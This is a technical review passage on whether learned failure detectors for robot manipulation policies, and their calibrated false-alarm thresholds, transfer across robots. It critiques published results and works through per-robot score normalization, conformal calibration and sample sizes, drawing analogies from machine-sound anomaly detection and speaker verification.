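Differences in units, timing and cameras give reasons to expect a threshold set on one robot to fail on another, but only one published test seems to have moved both a learned detector and its threshold to a different robot without changing either. In that test, Huang and colleagues applied ActProbe, their action-only detector, to 24 recorded attempts by a humanoid. Other studies changed the robot but retrained the detector, reset the threshold or measured something other than alarms.

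Sygulla and Rixen suggested in *Learning the Noise of Failure* (2021) that one classifier might serve several robots. To represent a different robot, they used the same simulated humanoid but counted only its knee and ankle joints, and the failure detection rate fell from 97.9% to 90.6%.

### A simulated arm's threshold on a real humanoid

Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on rollouts of the policy GR00T in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with a Franka arm, and set the threshold there at $\alpha$ = 15%. Then they ran the same policy on a Unitree G1-D, a real two-armed humanoid. The robot had twelve attempts at putting a yellow pear in a small dish and twelve at putting a milk carton in it. Neither the objects nor the dish had appeared in the simulated training runs.

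The team recorded the policy's actions and the outcomes, then ran the detector on each recording afterwards and checked whether its highest score crossed the threshold. They did the same with two other detectors trained and calibrated on the same simulated data: SAFE-MLP, the *SAFE* probe that adds up its scores, and STAC-Single, a version of Sentinel's consistency score that needs only one sampled chunk per call. A verdict is correct if the detector raises an alarm on a failure or no alarm on a success.

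| Detector | Pear | Milk carton | Both tasks | 95% interval for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 46% | 26 to 67% |
| SAFE-MLP | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 21% | 7 to 42% |
| STAC-Single | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4% | 0.1 to 21% |

For single tasks the intervals are wider, at 21 to 79% for ActProbe's six correct verdicts and 15 to 72% for its five.

Huang and colleagues conclude that ActProbe transfers from simulation to a real robot. It beat the other two detectors, but its best result was six correct out of twelve attempts, which a rule that ignores the robot can at least match. If $F$ of the twelve attempts fail, always raising an alarm is correct $F$ times and never raising one is correct $12-F$ times, so the better of these two rules is correct at least six times. The paper doesn't report how many attempts succeeded, so the better rule may have been correct much more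 often.

Without the split between successful and failed attempts, the false-alarm rate is also unknown. ActProbe gave six wrong verdicts in twelve attempts at the pear task. If all twelve attempts succeeded, all six were false alarms, a rate of 50%. If six succeeded and six failed, the false-alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The measured rate could have stayed within the promised 15% only if at most seven pear attempts and at most five milk carton attempts succeeded.

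STAC-Single's score of zero is strange, because reversing all its verdicts would have given a perfect score. The simplest explanation is that all twelve pear attempts ended the same way and STAC-Single made the same error each time. If they all succeeded, its threshold was far too low for the humanoid, and if they all failed, it was too high. It seems likelier that they failed and STAC-Single raised no alarms, because a policy moved from a simulated arm to a real humanoid probably fails often. In that case, ActProbe may have scored higher mainly because it raised more alarms.

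Its lead over STAC-Single is very unlikely to be due to chance. All three detectors judged the same 24 recordings, and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01 regardless of how much the two detectors' errors overlapped. For its lead over SAFE-MLP, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the overlap.

This test changed much more than the robot. The arm was simulated and the humanoid was real, with new cameras, objects and instructions. The instruction can matter because it sets the starting state of ActProbe's recurrent network. In simulation, giving ActProbe an instruction from an unrelated kind of task lowered its AUROC on tasks such as opening drawers from 0.83 to 0.49. Because so much changed at once between the arm and the humanoid, the 24 attempts cannot show which change caused the errors.

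STAC-Single's poor result may have little to do with the humanoid. *SAFE* tested the same score with the policy π0-FAST. On a simulated Franka arm, the score's AUROC was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.81 on new ones. On a real Franka, it was 0.45 and 0.38, so failures tended to score lower than successes. Both tests used the same type of arm, but they differed in the tasks, the policy's training, and whether the arm was simulated or real.

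### A new policy on the same robot

Huang and colleagues also applied the detector trained on GR00T to π0.5 in the same simulated kitchen, without retraining it. Over the first quarter of each rollout, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories. When they trained ActProbe on π0.5's own rollouts, it scored 0.70 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones. They interpret the transfer result as evidence that failures share a signature across policies, although an AUROC of 0.58 is only slightly better than chance. They measured only how well the detector ranked rollouts, not how many false alarms the old threshold would have caused.

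In another experiment, they used ActProbe to stop failing rollouts early while a policy was still learning. Although this involved only one policy on one robot, they retrained the detector and reset the threshold at every training step. They said they did this to keep the operating point from drifting as the policy improved.

Transfer between policies can also depend on the direction. *Foresight* (2026) presents a detector that uses the internal features of a world model. On a ReactorX arm, a version trained on π0.5 rollouts had an AUROC of 0.94 on rollouts of ACT, another policy. A version trained on ACT rollouts had an AUROC of only 0.56 on π0.5 rollouts. The paper suggests that the second version's training data contained no recoveries from mistakes, so it classified recoveries as failures. If a policy retries more often on a new robot, a detector could make the same error, although nobody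 has tested this.

*ReAP* (2026) moves both a failure detector and its calibrated threshold between policies on the LIBERO-10 tasks, but the robot stays the same. The detector uses camera images and proposed actions.

### A supervisor that answers in words

*FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model as a supervisor that checks the policy whenever the gripper is about to open or close. The supervisor receives the current image and a question, such as whether the robot should close its gripper in the next step. It outputs either yes, or no with a correction, such as a small move upward. The team fine-tuned one supervisor only on data from the Google Robot, then used it on a simulated WidowX. They describe the task success rates as competitive.

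Words may well transfer better than action magnitudes, because a gripper hovering to the left of a cup looks like a mistake on either arm, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't depend on action units. But the corrections still depend on numbers. Fixed cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.1 determine which movements in the training data count as small or large, and software converts the words back into step sizes. A robot with different action units would need new cutoffs.

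Task success is a weak test of this supervisor because the policy does nearly as well without one. In a separate comparison on two WidowX tasks, with 24 attempts at each, the policy succeeded 19 and 18 times with its usual supervisor and 17 times on each task with none. A transferred supervisor that approved every action would therefore have seemed to work nearly as well. The supervisor made more difference when the team randomly disturbed the hand's position. The policy then succeeded 15 and 12 times with it, and 13 and 6 times without it. Repeating the cross-robot test with these disturbances would be more informative.

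The cross-robot results also don't include how often the supervisor rejected good actions or approved bad ones. The supervisor answers yes or no instead of giving a score, so it has no threshold to transfer.

### Detectors refitted for each robot

*SAFE* used three robots, each with its own detector. It set each robot's threshold band separately, using about a third of that robot's rollouts on familiar tasks, or roughly 60 successes. The Google Robot and the WidowX each had four simulated tasks with 100 rollouts per task. The real Franka had 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures per task.

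These results show that one method can produce useful detectors for several robots if an engineer can record successes and failures on each. They don't show whether a detector built for one robot, or its threshold, would work on another. The paper also averages its metrics over the Google Robot and the WidowX, so readers can't compare the two robots' false-alarm rates, even under separate thresholds.

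Ahmed and colleagues likewise refitted their feature-based detectors for a real arm, using at most 14 failures per task. The version they had chosen in advance gave a false alarm on one of only eight successes, a rate of 13% with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 53%.

*SAFECAST* (2026) is closer to a transfer test. It takes a probe trained on simulated π0 rollouts, resets the threshold on real runs, and tests the result on real rollouts from DROID, a platform built around Franka arms. The AUROC was 0.41, and a probe trained on real runs scored 0.23. Both values are below 0.5, so the probes ranked rollouts worse than chance, which resetting the threshold cannot fix.

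The transferred probe also had an F1 score of 0.52, averaged over several alarm settings. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and it can seem acceptable even when the probe ranks runs poorly. If 35% of the runs failed, an alarm on every run would give the same F1.

Some developers assume that thresholds will not transfer and set one per robot. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses a threshold on the policy's uncertainty to decide when to examine part of an image more closely. It uses one threshold for four sets of LIBERO tasks but different ones for the Google Robot and the Franka, because the scale of the uncertainty depends on the action normalization and the control interface. This agrees with the arithmetic on action units, but the paper reports no results for a threshold shared between robots. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which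 lets a policy decline to act, uses contact-force limits derived from simulation and calls their transfer to real robots "the central open question".

### Judges tested on many robots

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), the widest comparison across robots, tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The models classified each finished recording as a success or a failure, so they could not stop a robot in time, and they used no calibrated threshold. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

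The table gives the balanced accuracy of the two best models on seven of the sources.

| Robot | Task | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka | Moving objects between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Franka | Mixed tasks in several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Franka | Assembling small parts | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| UR5 | Picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| WidowX | Household tasks | 0.79 | 0.71 |
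| SO-101 | Stacking, inserting and folding | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| SO-100 | Kitchen tasks | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Gemini's scores vary more across the three Franka sources than across the four other robots. The bin task, which has only 13 successes, is Gemini's best source in the table and Gemma's second worst, so the robot alone does not explain the differences. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models do well when an object's movement reveals the outcome and poorly when the outcome depends on contact, such as whether a part is fully inserted. They also checked some of the errors by hand and saw no sign that accuracy depended on the robot, though they stress that this was not a statistical test.

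Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse on sources unlike their training data. One of them, Guardian, scored 0.74 and 0.85 on the two sources closest to its training data. It averaged 0.60 on the other eleven sources that included both successes and failures, while the general-purpose model it was built from averaged 0.64. Guardian's training had improved its scores on familiar recordings but slightly lowered them elsewhere.

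Another detector, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in the test set were failures, so a detector that labeled every attempt a failure would have scored about the same. Navasardyan and colleagues ran RoboFAC-7B on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same dataset. It labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, a false-alarm rate of 93%.

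### What else changed with the robot

None of these tests changed only the robot.

| Detector or benchmark | Robots | What else differed | Threshold | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | Simulated Franka to real G1-D | Simulation or reality, cameras, objects, instructions | Kept | Correct verdicts |
| FPC-VLA | Google Robot to simulated WidowX | Real or simulated images, scenes, tasks | None | Task success |
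| SAFECAST | Simulation to real Franka | Simulation or reality, scenes | Reset on real runs | F1 and AUROC |
| Foresight | ReactorX and Franka | Policy, tasks | Not needed for the measure | AUROC |
| FailBench | Several arms | Policies, cameras, tasks, labels, causes of failure | None | Balanced accuracy |

*Foresight* presents the test in its row as evidence of generalization across embodiments. The ReactorX ran three policies on tabletop arrangement tasks, while the Franka used a fourth policy to pick up a toy.

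A new robot may also differ in ways that are easier to overlook, such as its control frequency, its action normalizer, or an operator who stops its failures sooner. It may also fail more often, which changes some measures even if the detector behaves as before. Suppose a detector catches 70% of failures and gives false alarms on 15% of successes. Its F1 score is 0.61 if 20% of attempts fail and 0.81 if 80% fail. Someone comparing F1 scores might wrongly conclude that the detector works better on the robot that fails more.

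### Why AUROC can't replace false-alarm rates

No published study seems to report a separate false-alarm rate for each robot under one shared threshold. Many papers report AUROC for several robots, but a shift in one robot's scores can make a shared threshold unusable without changing that robot's AUROC or the average across robots.

Pooling rollouts from different robots before computing AUROC can inflate the result. Suppose robot A succeeds 90% of the time and robot B fails 90% of the time, with equally many rollouts from each. On each robot, the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and are unrelated to the outcome, but B's scores average 3 points higher. The AUROC is 0.5 within each robot but 0.89 in the pooled data, because most high scores come from B, which usually fails. A threshold midway between the two averages would flag nearly every rollout on B, including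 its successes.

AUROC and balanced accuracy can disagree in the same test. In one *Foresight* test that moved the detector between policies, the AUROC was 0.64 and the balanced accuracy was 0.90. If both figures used the same scores and one constant threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would imply an AUROC of at least 0.80. The two figures must therefore come from different scores or a varying threshold, so the AUROC would be a poor guide to how the alarms perform. Balanced accuracy isn't enough either, since 0.75 could mean that the detector missed half the failures but raised no false alarms, or that it caught every failure but raised false alarms on half the successes.

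A better test could build on the simulated robots of Hwang and colleagues, who changed the gripper, arm, controller or cameras while keeping the tasks the same. An engineer would set a threshold on the original robot, keep the same threshold after each change, and count alarms separately for successful and failed runs. The test would need many successful runs, because one false alarm in 12 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 38%, while ten in 100 narrow the range to between 5 and 18%.

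## Normalizing scores for each robot

If a new robot shifts or stretches the failure scores, an engineer can rescale them using statistics from recorded runs on that robot with the same sensor setup, then compare them with the old threshold. This is called per-robot normalization. An action normalizer similarly rescales commands, but the failure scores can still differ between robots, as they do for the WidowX and the Google robot. Whether per-robot normalization restores the target false-alarm rate depends partly on the formula but mostly on which runs the statistics come from.

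### Formulas and the data they need

An alarm depends on a rollout's highest score, so let $M$ be that score. The statistics below describe the highest scores of successful rollouts on robot $r$. The simplest method divides by a scale:

$$z = \frac{M}{c_r}$$

Sometimes the engineer can calculate $c_r$ without any recordings. For example, if a new controller doubles every action, $c_r$ is 4 for TCE. Otherwise, $c_r$ can be the average or standard deviation of $M$ over successful rollouts. Dividing by $c_r$ can't remove an offset, so if successful rollouts score 0 to 2 on one robot and 10 to 12 on another, no choice of $c_r$ makes the two ranges match.

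Subtracting the mean $\mu_r$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ corrects both an offset and a constant factor:

$$z = \frac{M-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

A very consistent robot can have such a small $\sigma_r$ that dividing by it makes harmless deviations look huge. Liu and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the spread when they standardize scores in *CheckVLA*.

One freak score can move the mean and especially the standard deviation. The median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) are less sensitive:

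$$z = \frac{M-\text{median}_r}{Q_{75,r}-Q_{25,r}}$$

The last method replaces the score with its rank among the robot's own successes. With $n$ successful rollouts whose highest scores are $M_1,\dots,M_n$, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : M_i \ge M\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the rollouts that satisfy the condition. If 2 of 50 successes scored at least as high as the current rollout, $p$ is 3/51, or 5.9%. The detector raises an alarm when $p$ is at most $\alpha$. Mapping scores to the robot's own quantiles is the same idea without the two added ones.

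| Method | Differences it can remove | Data from the new robot |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by a known factor | A constant factor | None |
| Divide by an estimated scale | A constant factor | Successful policy rollouts |
| Mean and standard deviation | An offset and a factor | Successful policy rollouts |
| Median and interquartile range | An offset and a factor | Successful policy rollouts; a few extreme outliers do little harm |
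| Quantiles or p-values | Any increasing distortion | Successful policy rollouts, with a minimum number for each $\alpha$ |

For a learned detector, it also matters whether the engineer normalizes the inputs or the output. Huang and colleagues standardize ActProbe's inputs, so recomputing the standardization statistics on a new robot can bring the inputs back to the range the network learned from. Rescaling the output afterwards can't undo the effect of unfamiliar inputs on the network.

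### Runs without success labels

Computing the statistics from all of the new robot's runs, failures included, avoids the work of labeling them but makes the detector miss more failures. In the made-up example from before, successes average 0, failures average 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff allows 10% false alarms. If 20% of the runs fail, including them raises the mean from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.28. The cutoff then rises from a raw score of 1.28 to 2.04. False alarms fall from 10% to 2%, but the detector catches only 48% of failures instead of 76%.

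Normalizing by the median and interquartile range helps only a little, catching 54% of failures with 3% false alarms, because the failures' scores overlap with those of the successes and shift the quartiles too. Quantile mapping on the same unlabeled runs does no better, catching 44% with 2% false alarms. With all three methods, the threshold rises with the policy's failure rate, so the detector is least sensitive on the robot that fails most often.

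### The condition for sharing a threshold

After normalization, a shared cutoff $c$ gives robot $r$ the false-alarm rate

$$\Pr(z > c \mid \text{success on robot } r).$$

The old rate carries over exactly if the same share of normalized success scores lies above the cutoff $c$ on every robot. For this to hold at every $\alpha$ up to 10%, the top 10% of these scores must have the same distribution on every robot, though the lower 90% can differ. If the engineer only wants to keep the rate at or below $\alpha$, it's enough that no robot has a larger share of scores above $c$ than the robot used to set it.

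Standardized scores from two robots can have the same mean and standard deviation but different tails, so the same cutoff can produce different false-alarm rates. Suppose scores for successes on the original robot are normally distributed, and an engineer sets cutoffs for 10%, 5% and 1% false alarms, which lie 1.28, 1.64 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. On the new robot, scores for successes follow an exponential distribution, in which most scores are low and a few are very high. Standardization gives both robots a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the probability of exceeding a cutoff $c$ on the new robot is $e^{-(1+c)}$. The table shows the resulting false-alarm rates, and the rates for scores spread evenly between two limits, which could happen with a detector whose output can't exceed 1.

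| Success scores on the new robot | Normalization | Target 10% | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Mean and standard deviation | 10.2% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Exponential | Median and interquartile range | 17.6% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| Evenly spread | Mean and standard deviation | 13.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Evenly spread | Median and interquartile range | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The 10.2% false-alarm rate is close to its target only because the two tails happen to cross near there. An engineer who checked the new robot at 10% would find nothing wrong, and might then lower the target to 1% and get 3.6 times as many false alarms as expected. The median and interquartile range do worse on the exponential scores because they are designed to be insensitive to extreme scores, which are the ones that set off false alarms.

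The error is harder to notice when the detector moves the other way, from the robot with exponential scores to the one with normal scores. The cutoff that gives the first robot a 1% false-alarm rate lies 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the second robot would have almost no false alarms. But if the second robot's failures score an average of two standard deviations above its successes, the detector would catch 5% of them, compared with 37% at the correct 1% cutoff for that robot.

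The tails of real robots' scores could easily differ in this way. One arm might move smoothly every time, while another sometimes bumps the object and recovers. Recording more successes gives better estimates of the mean and spread, but it doesn't change the shape of the tail.

The statistics must also describe the highest score in each rollout, not the scores at single steps. Two robots can have the same distribution of normalized step scores and still need different thresholds because one performs more checks per rollout, so its highest score tends to be larger.

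### Quantile mapping is a separate threshold for each robot

Quantile mapping meets the tail condition for any score distribution, apart from sampling error, because it gives each robot its own threshold. This follows from the definition of the p-value.

1. The alarm condition $p \le \alpha$ means $1+\#\{i : M_i \ge M\} \le \alpha(n+1)$.
2. Let $m$ be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. The condition then says that fewer than $m$ of the robot's recorded successes scored at least $M$.
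3. This is true exactly when $M$ exceeds the $m$-th largest recorded score.
4. The $m$-th largest of $n$ scores is the $k$-th smallest, with $k = n+1-m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

This $k$ is the rank that ordinary conformal calibration uses. With 50 successes and $\alpha$ = 10%, $m$ is 5, so the alarm goes off above the fifth-largest score, which is the 46th smallest, as before. The robots share only the cutoff of 0.10, which is the false-alarm rate the engineer chose. The error control comes entirely from the new robot's own successful rollouts, and the p-value can't be computed without them.

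P-values are still practical because an operator with twelve robots can read one scale and change one setting. But every score above the highest recorded success gets the same p-value, $1/(n+1)$, so the p-value doesn't show how far above it the score is. A standardized score keeps that information, which a recovery system may need.

A single cutoff set on the pooled normalized scores of several robots gives a weaker guarantee. If new rollouts come from the robots in the same proportions as the calibration rollouts, the false-alarm rate stays within $\alpha$ on average, but it can exceed $\alpha$ on an individual robot. With a 1% target, pooling the normal and exponential robots equally would give a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on the normal robot and 1.9% on the exponential one.

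### Demonstrations as a substitute

Engineers often have demonstrations on a new robot before they have any policy rollouts, because they train the policy on the demonstrations. Scores from the two sources can differ. Human operators pause and correct themselves, which may raise some scores. The policy drifts into positions that no operator showed it, which raises novelty scores. A detector trained on the same demonstrations may also score them too low, since it has already fitted them. Demonstrations contain no predicted action chunks, so engineers have to run the policy on the recorded images to get consistency scores, and those images don't show the results of the policy's own mistakes.

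Let $\mu_D$ and $\sigma_D$ be the mean and standard deviation for demonstrations, and $\mu_P$ and $\sigma_P$ those for the policy's successful rollouts. Normalizing a policy rollout with the demonstration statistics gives

$$\frac{M-\mu_D}{\sigma_D} = \frac{\mu_P-\mu_D}{\sigma_D} + \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D}\cdot\frac{M-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}.$$

The last fraction is the score the engineer wanted, and the other terms shift and rescale it. If the shift and scale were the same on every robot, a shared cutoff set on normalized policy rollouts would account for them. There is little reason to expect this, because operators, control interfaces and policies differ between robots.

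Suppose demonstrations and the policy's successes have the same score distribution on the original robot, but on the new one the demonstrations' scores are twice as spread out, perhaps because the control interface is clumsy. The 10% cutoff then lies 2.56 policy standard deviations above the mean. False alarms drop from 10% to 0.5%, and detection drops from 76% to 29% if failures average two standard deviations above successes. If the policy's successes instead score higher than the demonstrations, false alarms and detections both rise. In FoMo-FD's surgical tests, the policy's scores were lower and less spread out than the demonstrations', which would make a detector raise too few alarms.

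Policy rollouts can also be unrepresentative if alarms interrupt them. Interrupted runs can't be recorded as ordinary successes, so the data lacks the highest-scoring successes and the new threshold is too low. Liu and colleagues avoid this by recording rollouts with the monitor running but unable to intervene.

### How many successes are enough

The conformal rank $k$ can't exceed the number of recorded successes $n$. This requires

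$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}-1,$$

or at least 9 successes for a 10% false-alarm rate, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Under quantile mapping with fewer, even the highest possible score has a p-value above $\alpha$, so the detector never raises an alarm. At the minimum, the threshold is simply the highest score among the recorded successes.

With so few successes, a single calibration can miss its target by a wide margin. After calibrating on 19 successes, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% when all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the score distribution. The probability of this is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%, so about one in seven calibrations that target 5% would give a rate above 10%. The last column of the table gives the number of successes needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the target, if the threshold is again the highest score.

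| Target false-alarm rate | Minimum successes | Chance that the true rate is more than double the target | Successes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 13.4% | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 13.5% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 13.5% | 299 |

These counts don't include failed attempts. A policy that succeeds half the time needs about 38 attempts to produce 19 successes and about 200 to produce 99.

Mean-and-spread normalization produces a threshold from any handful of runs, but a small sample leads to more false alarms than intended. Suppose success scores are normally distributed on both robots, the original robot has plenty of data, and the engineer estimates the new robot's mean and standard deviation from ten successes. Averaged over possible samples of ten, cutoffs meant to give false-alarm rates of 10%, 5% and 1% actually give 12.6%, 7.6% and 2.7%. This is the best case, because it assumes exactly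 the right tail shape. With ten successes, normalization may still be better than having no finite threshold for 5%, as long as nobody describes the 5% rate as guaranteed.

### Using the same rollouts twice

An engineer with few successful runs may want to use all of them both to estimate the normalizer and to set the threshold. This does no harm with one robot and a constant threshold, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change the order of the runs' maximum scores. The threshold therefore ends up at the same raw score as it would without normalization.

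The usual proof fails when the normalizer changes over the rollout or when the engineer pools normalized scores from several robots. The mean and spread are then fitted to the calibration rollouts but not to the new one. The calibration rollouts therefore look more ordinary than the new rollout even when all of them come from the same process, so they are no longer exchangeable with it.

Using the same successes to normalize scores and to set the height of the threshold band can cause many more false alarms than intended. In any set of $n$ numbers, none can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations above the set's mean. For ten rollouts this limit is 2.85. Suppose an engineer computes a mean and standard deviation at each of 50 time steps from ten successes, then sets the band's height from the same ten. The band can't be higher than 2.85 standard deviations at any step, because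 no calibration rollout can be. New successes can exceed this limit. If scores are normal and independent between steps, at least 45% of new successes will cross the band somewhere, although the engineer asked for 10%.

The proof becomes valid again if the successes are split into two groups, one for computing the mean and spread and one for setting the threshold, as Xu and colleagues do for their band. The second group and any new success are then normalized with the same formula, which none of them influenced, so the ranking argument applies. Liu and colleagues also split their successful runs this way, but their bound covers only the first unnecessary intervention in an episode.

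After a split, the guarantee still holds if the first group is small or even consists of demonstrations, as long as the second group contains successful policy rollouts from the new robot. A poor normalizer gives the band a poor shape, so the detector may miss more failures, but the false-alarm bound still holds. Splitting requires more data, because at $\alpha$ = 10% the engineer needs at least nine successes for the threshold in addition to those for the normalizer.

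### Force limits for each task

A robot study shows how badly a single limit can fit different tasks, although the robot stayed the same. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, needed a contact force above which to label an action unsafe in ten simulated LIBERO tasks. With a limit of 50 newtons for every task, 92% of expert demonstrations with a packet of butter exceeded it, as did 22% of those with tomato sauce. They replaced it with a limit for each task,

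$$\text{limit} = \max(50\text{ N},\; q_{99}+10\text{ N}),$$

where $q_{99}$ is the 99th percentile of the peak force in 50 expert demonstrations. The limits ran from 50 newtons for cream cheese to 99 for ketchup and 260 for butter. The overall violation rate fell from 45% to 8.6%.

Much of this fall is automatic, since raising a limit can only reduce the number of violations. Basing the limit on normal behavior also means that a normal force is allowed even if it is unsafe. A force of 250 newtons is about the weight of 25 kilograms, and the simulation doesn't show that a real gripper could safely press on anything that hard. The violation rates also still ranged from 0% with cream cheese to 16% with tomato sauce. This could mean that the policy was rougher with some objects, or that the expert demonstrations didn't reflect the forces it ordinarily uses.

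Setting the force limits required more than a few demonstrations. On average, estimates of $q_{99}$ differed from the 50-demonstration values by 23% with 5 demonstrations, 15% with 10, and 8% with 25. The estimates fell as Singh and colleagues added demonstrations, from 112 to 89 newtons for ketchup. This is odd, because the highest values in a small sample are usually lower than those in a large one.

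They also compared one threshold for all tasks with a separate threshold for each task. The thresholds were applied to a learned risk score to decide whether the robot should act, and the goal was for at most 5% of executed actions to be unsafe. With the shared threshold, the ketchup task met this goal in 71% of random data splits. With separate thresholds, even the worst task met it in 93% of splits, but the robot acted on 74% of decisions instead of 80%.

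The stated guarantee is too strong because the calibration formula limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot declines to act. If the robot acts on 74% of decisions, a 5% limit across all decisions allows up to 6.8% of its executed actions to be unsafe.

Singh and colleagues also applied the risk predictor trained on OpenVLA-OFT to a different policy, π0-FAST. The 5% goal held in only 42% of splits, compared with 84% for a predictor trained on π0-FAST itself. Statistics collected for a robot may therefore need replacing whenever its policy changes.

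### Evidence from machine sounds

Published robot studies don't seem to report false-alarm rates before and after per-robot normalization. Research on faulty machines and on speakers' voices does include before-and-after results, but these are only analogies. A robot's data depend on its policy's earlier decisions, and the length of a rollout varies with the robot. Neither complication applies to recordings of fans or voices.

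In the DCASE challenge, an annual competition, entrants build detectors that recognize faulty machines by their sound after training only on normal clips. In recent editions, each machine has 990 training clips from its original conditions and 10 from changed operating or recording conditions. An engineer with many successful runs on one robot and ten on the next is in much the same position.

Normal sounds recorded in the changed conditions tend to be farther from the stored clips, so they set off false alarms. In *Deep Generic Representations for Domain-Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection*, Saengthong and Shinozaki (2024) measured each new clip's distance from each of the two sets of stored clips. They standardized each distance with its own mean and standard deviation, then used the smaller result as the score.

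Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, compared standardization with a method that doesn't need to know which condition a clip came from. In one version, the score for a new clip $x$ is

$$\min_y \frac{d(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(y,y_k)},$$

where $d$ is a distance, $y$ is a stored normal clip and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are its nearest stored neighbors. If stored clips are sparse around $y$, the divisor is large and a distant new clip looks less suspicious. Another version subtracts the sum instead of dividing by it, and did slightly better overall.

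Normalizing by local density can overcorrect. *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that a similar ratio greatly improved results for a fan in changed conditions, but results collapsed in its original conditions. The fan's original clips were so alike that the divisor was tiny, which turned small, harmless differences into high scores. A robot that repeats its motion almost perfectly could have the same problem.

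| Normalization | Original conditions, before and after | Changed conditions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized distances (Saengthong and Shinozaki) | 85.0 → 80.2 | 60.6 → 77.2 |
| Standardized scores (Wilkinghoff and colleagues) | 65.0 → 61.9 | 52.8 → 58.9 |
| Local density, subtracted (Wilkinghoff and colleagues) | 65.0 → 62.4 | 52.8 → 60.5 |
| Local density, divided, fan only (Zhou and Wang) | 86.2 → 32.4 | 55.7 → 86.3 |

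The figures are AUROC in percent, except those from Wilkinghoff and colleagues, which average AUROC with a version restricted to low false-alarm rates. Rescaling can change these figures because the competition compares normal clips from one condition with faulty clips from both. Every method raised the figures for the changed conditions and lowered them for the original ones. An engineer who normalizes scores across a fleet should therefore recheck the robot on which detection already worked.

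Performance also depended on which clips supplied the statistics. Wilkinghoff and colleagues standardized scores using all the test clips, including faulty ones, so the method could run only after the whole test set was available. Performance fell when they used scores from the training clips instead. Using training clips is the closest audio equivalent of normalizing a robot's scores with demonstrations, so this result is discouraging.

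Normalizing by machine also requires knowing which machine made the sound. Wilkinghoff, Imoto and Tan (2026), in *How Much Does Machine Identity Matter in Anomalous Sound Detection*, removed this information at test time. For one detector with local-density normalization, average performance fell from 67.3% to 65.4%. That was still above the 64.5% the same detector reached with the machine identified but without normalization. Engineers normally know which robot they are using, but the records may not mention a replaced gripper or a camera that someone knocked out of place.

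### Evidence from speaker verification

Speaker verification software scores how similar two voice recordings are and accepts a claimed identity if the score exceeds a threshold. Accepting an impostor is a false alarm, as is flagging a successful rollout as a failure, so impostor scores correspond to the scores of successful rollouts.

Speaker verification had an early version of the changed-camera problem, caused by differences between telephone handsets. *Handset-Dependent Background Models for Robust Text-Independent Speaker Recognition* reports that genuine speakers' scores formed two clusters, one mostly from matching handset types and the other from mismatched ones. One remedy, called hnorm, detects the handset type and standardizes the score with impostor statistics for that type. *Comparison of background normalization methods for text-independent speaker verification* reports large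 improvements from hnorm, especially with mismatched handsets. Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn (2000), in *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models*, also found that handset detection and score normalization greatly improved verification.

Modern systems often standardize a score twice, once with impostor statistics for each of the two recordings, and average the results. The adaptive version, which *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) sets out, uses only the most similar impostors for each recording:

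$$s' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+\frac{s-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

Whether normalization helps can depend on the choice of reference recordings. *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining and Language-Dependent Score Normalization* (2020) reports equal error rates, measured at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. The rate was 2.14% without normalization, 1.69% with Farsi reference speakers from the test's own domain, and 2.46% with speakers from VoxCeleb, a general collection.

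Standardizing scores against a reference set can make results worse, even when the set seems well matched. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified speakers in recorded meetings, using one threshold for all 53 registered speakers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system correctly named 81.6% of the speech segments from registered speakers. Standardizing each speaker's scores against an outside set of voices raised this to 85.3%. Standardizing them against the other registered speakers, whose recordings came from the same kind of meetings, lowered it to 41.7%.

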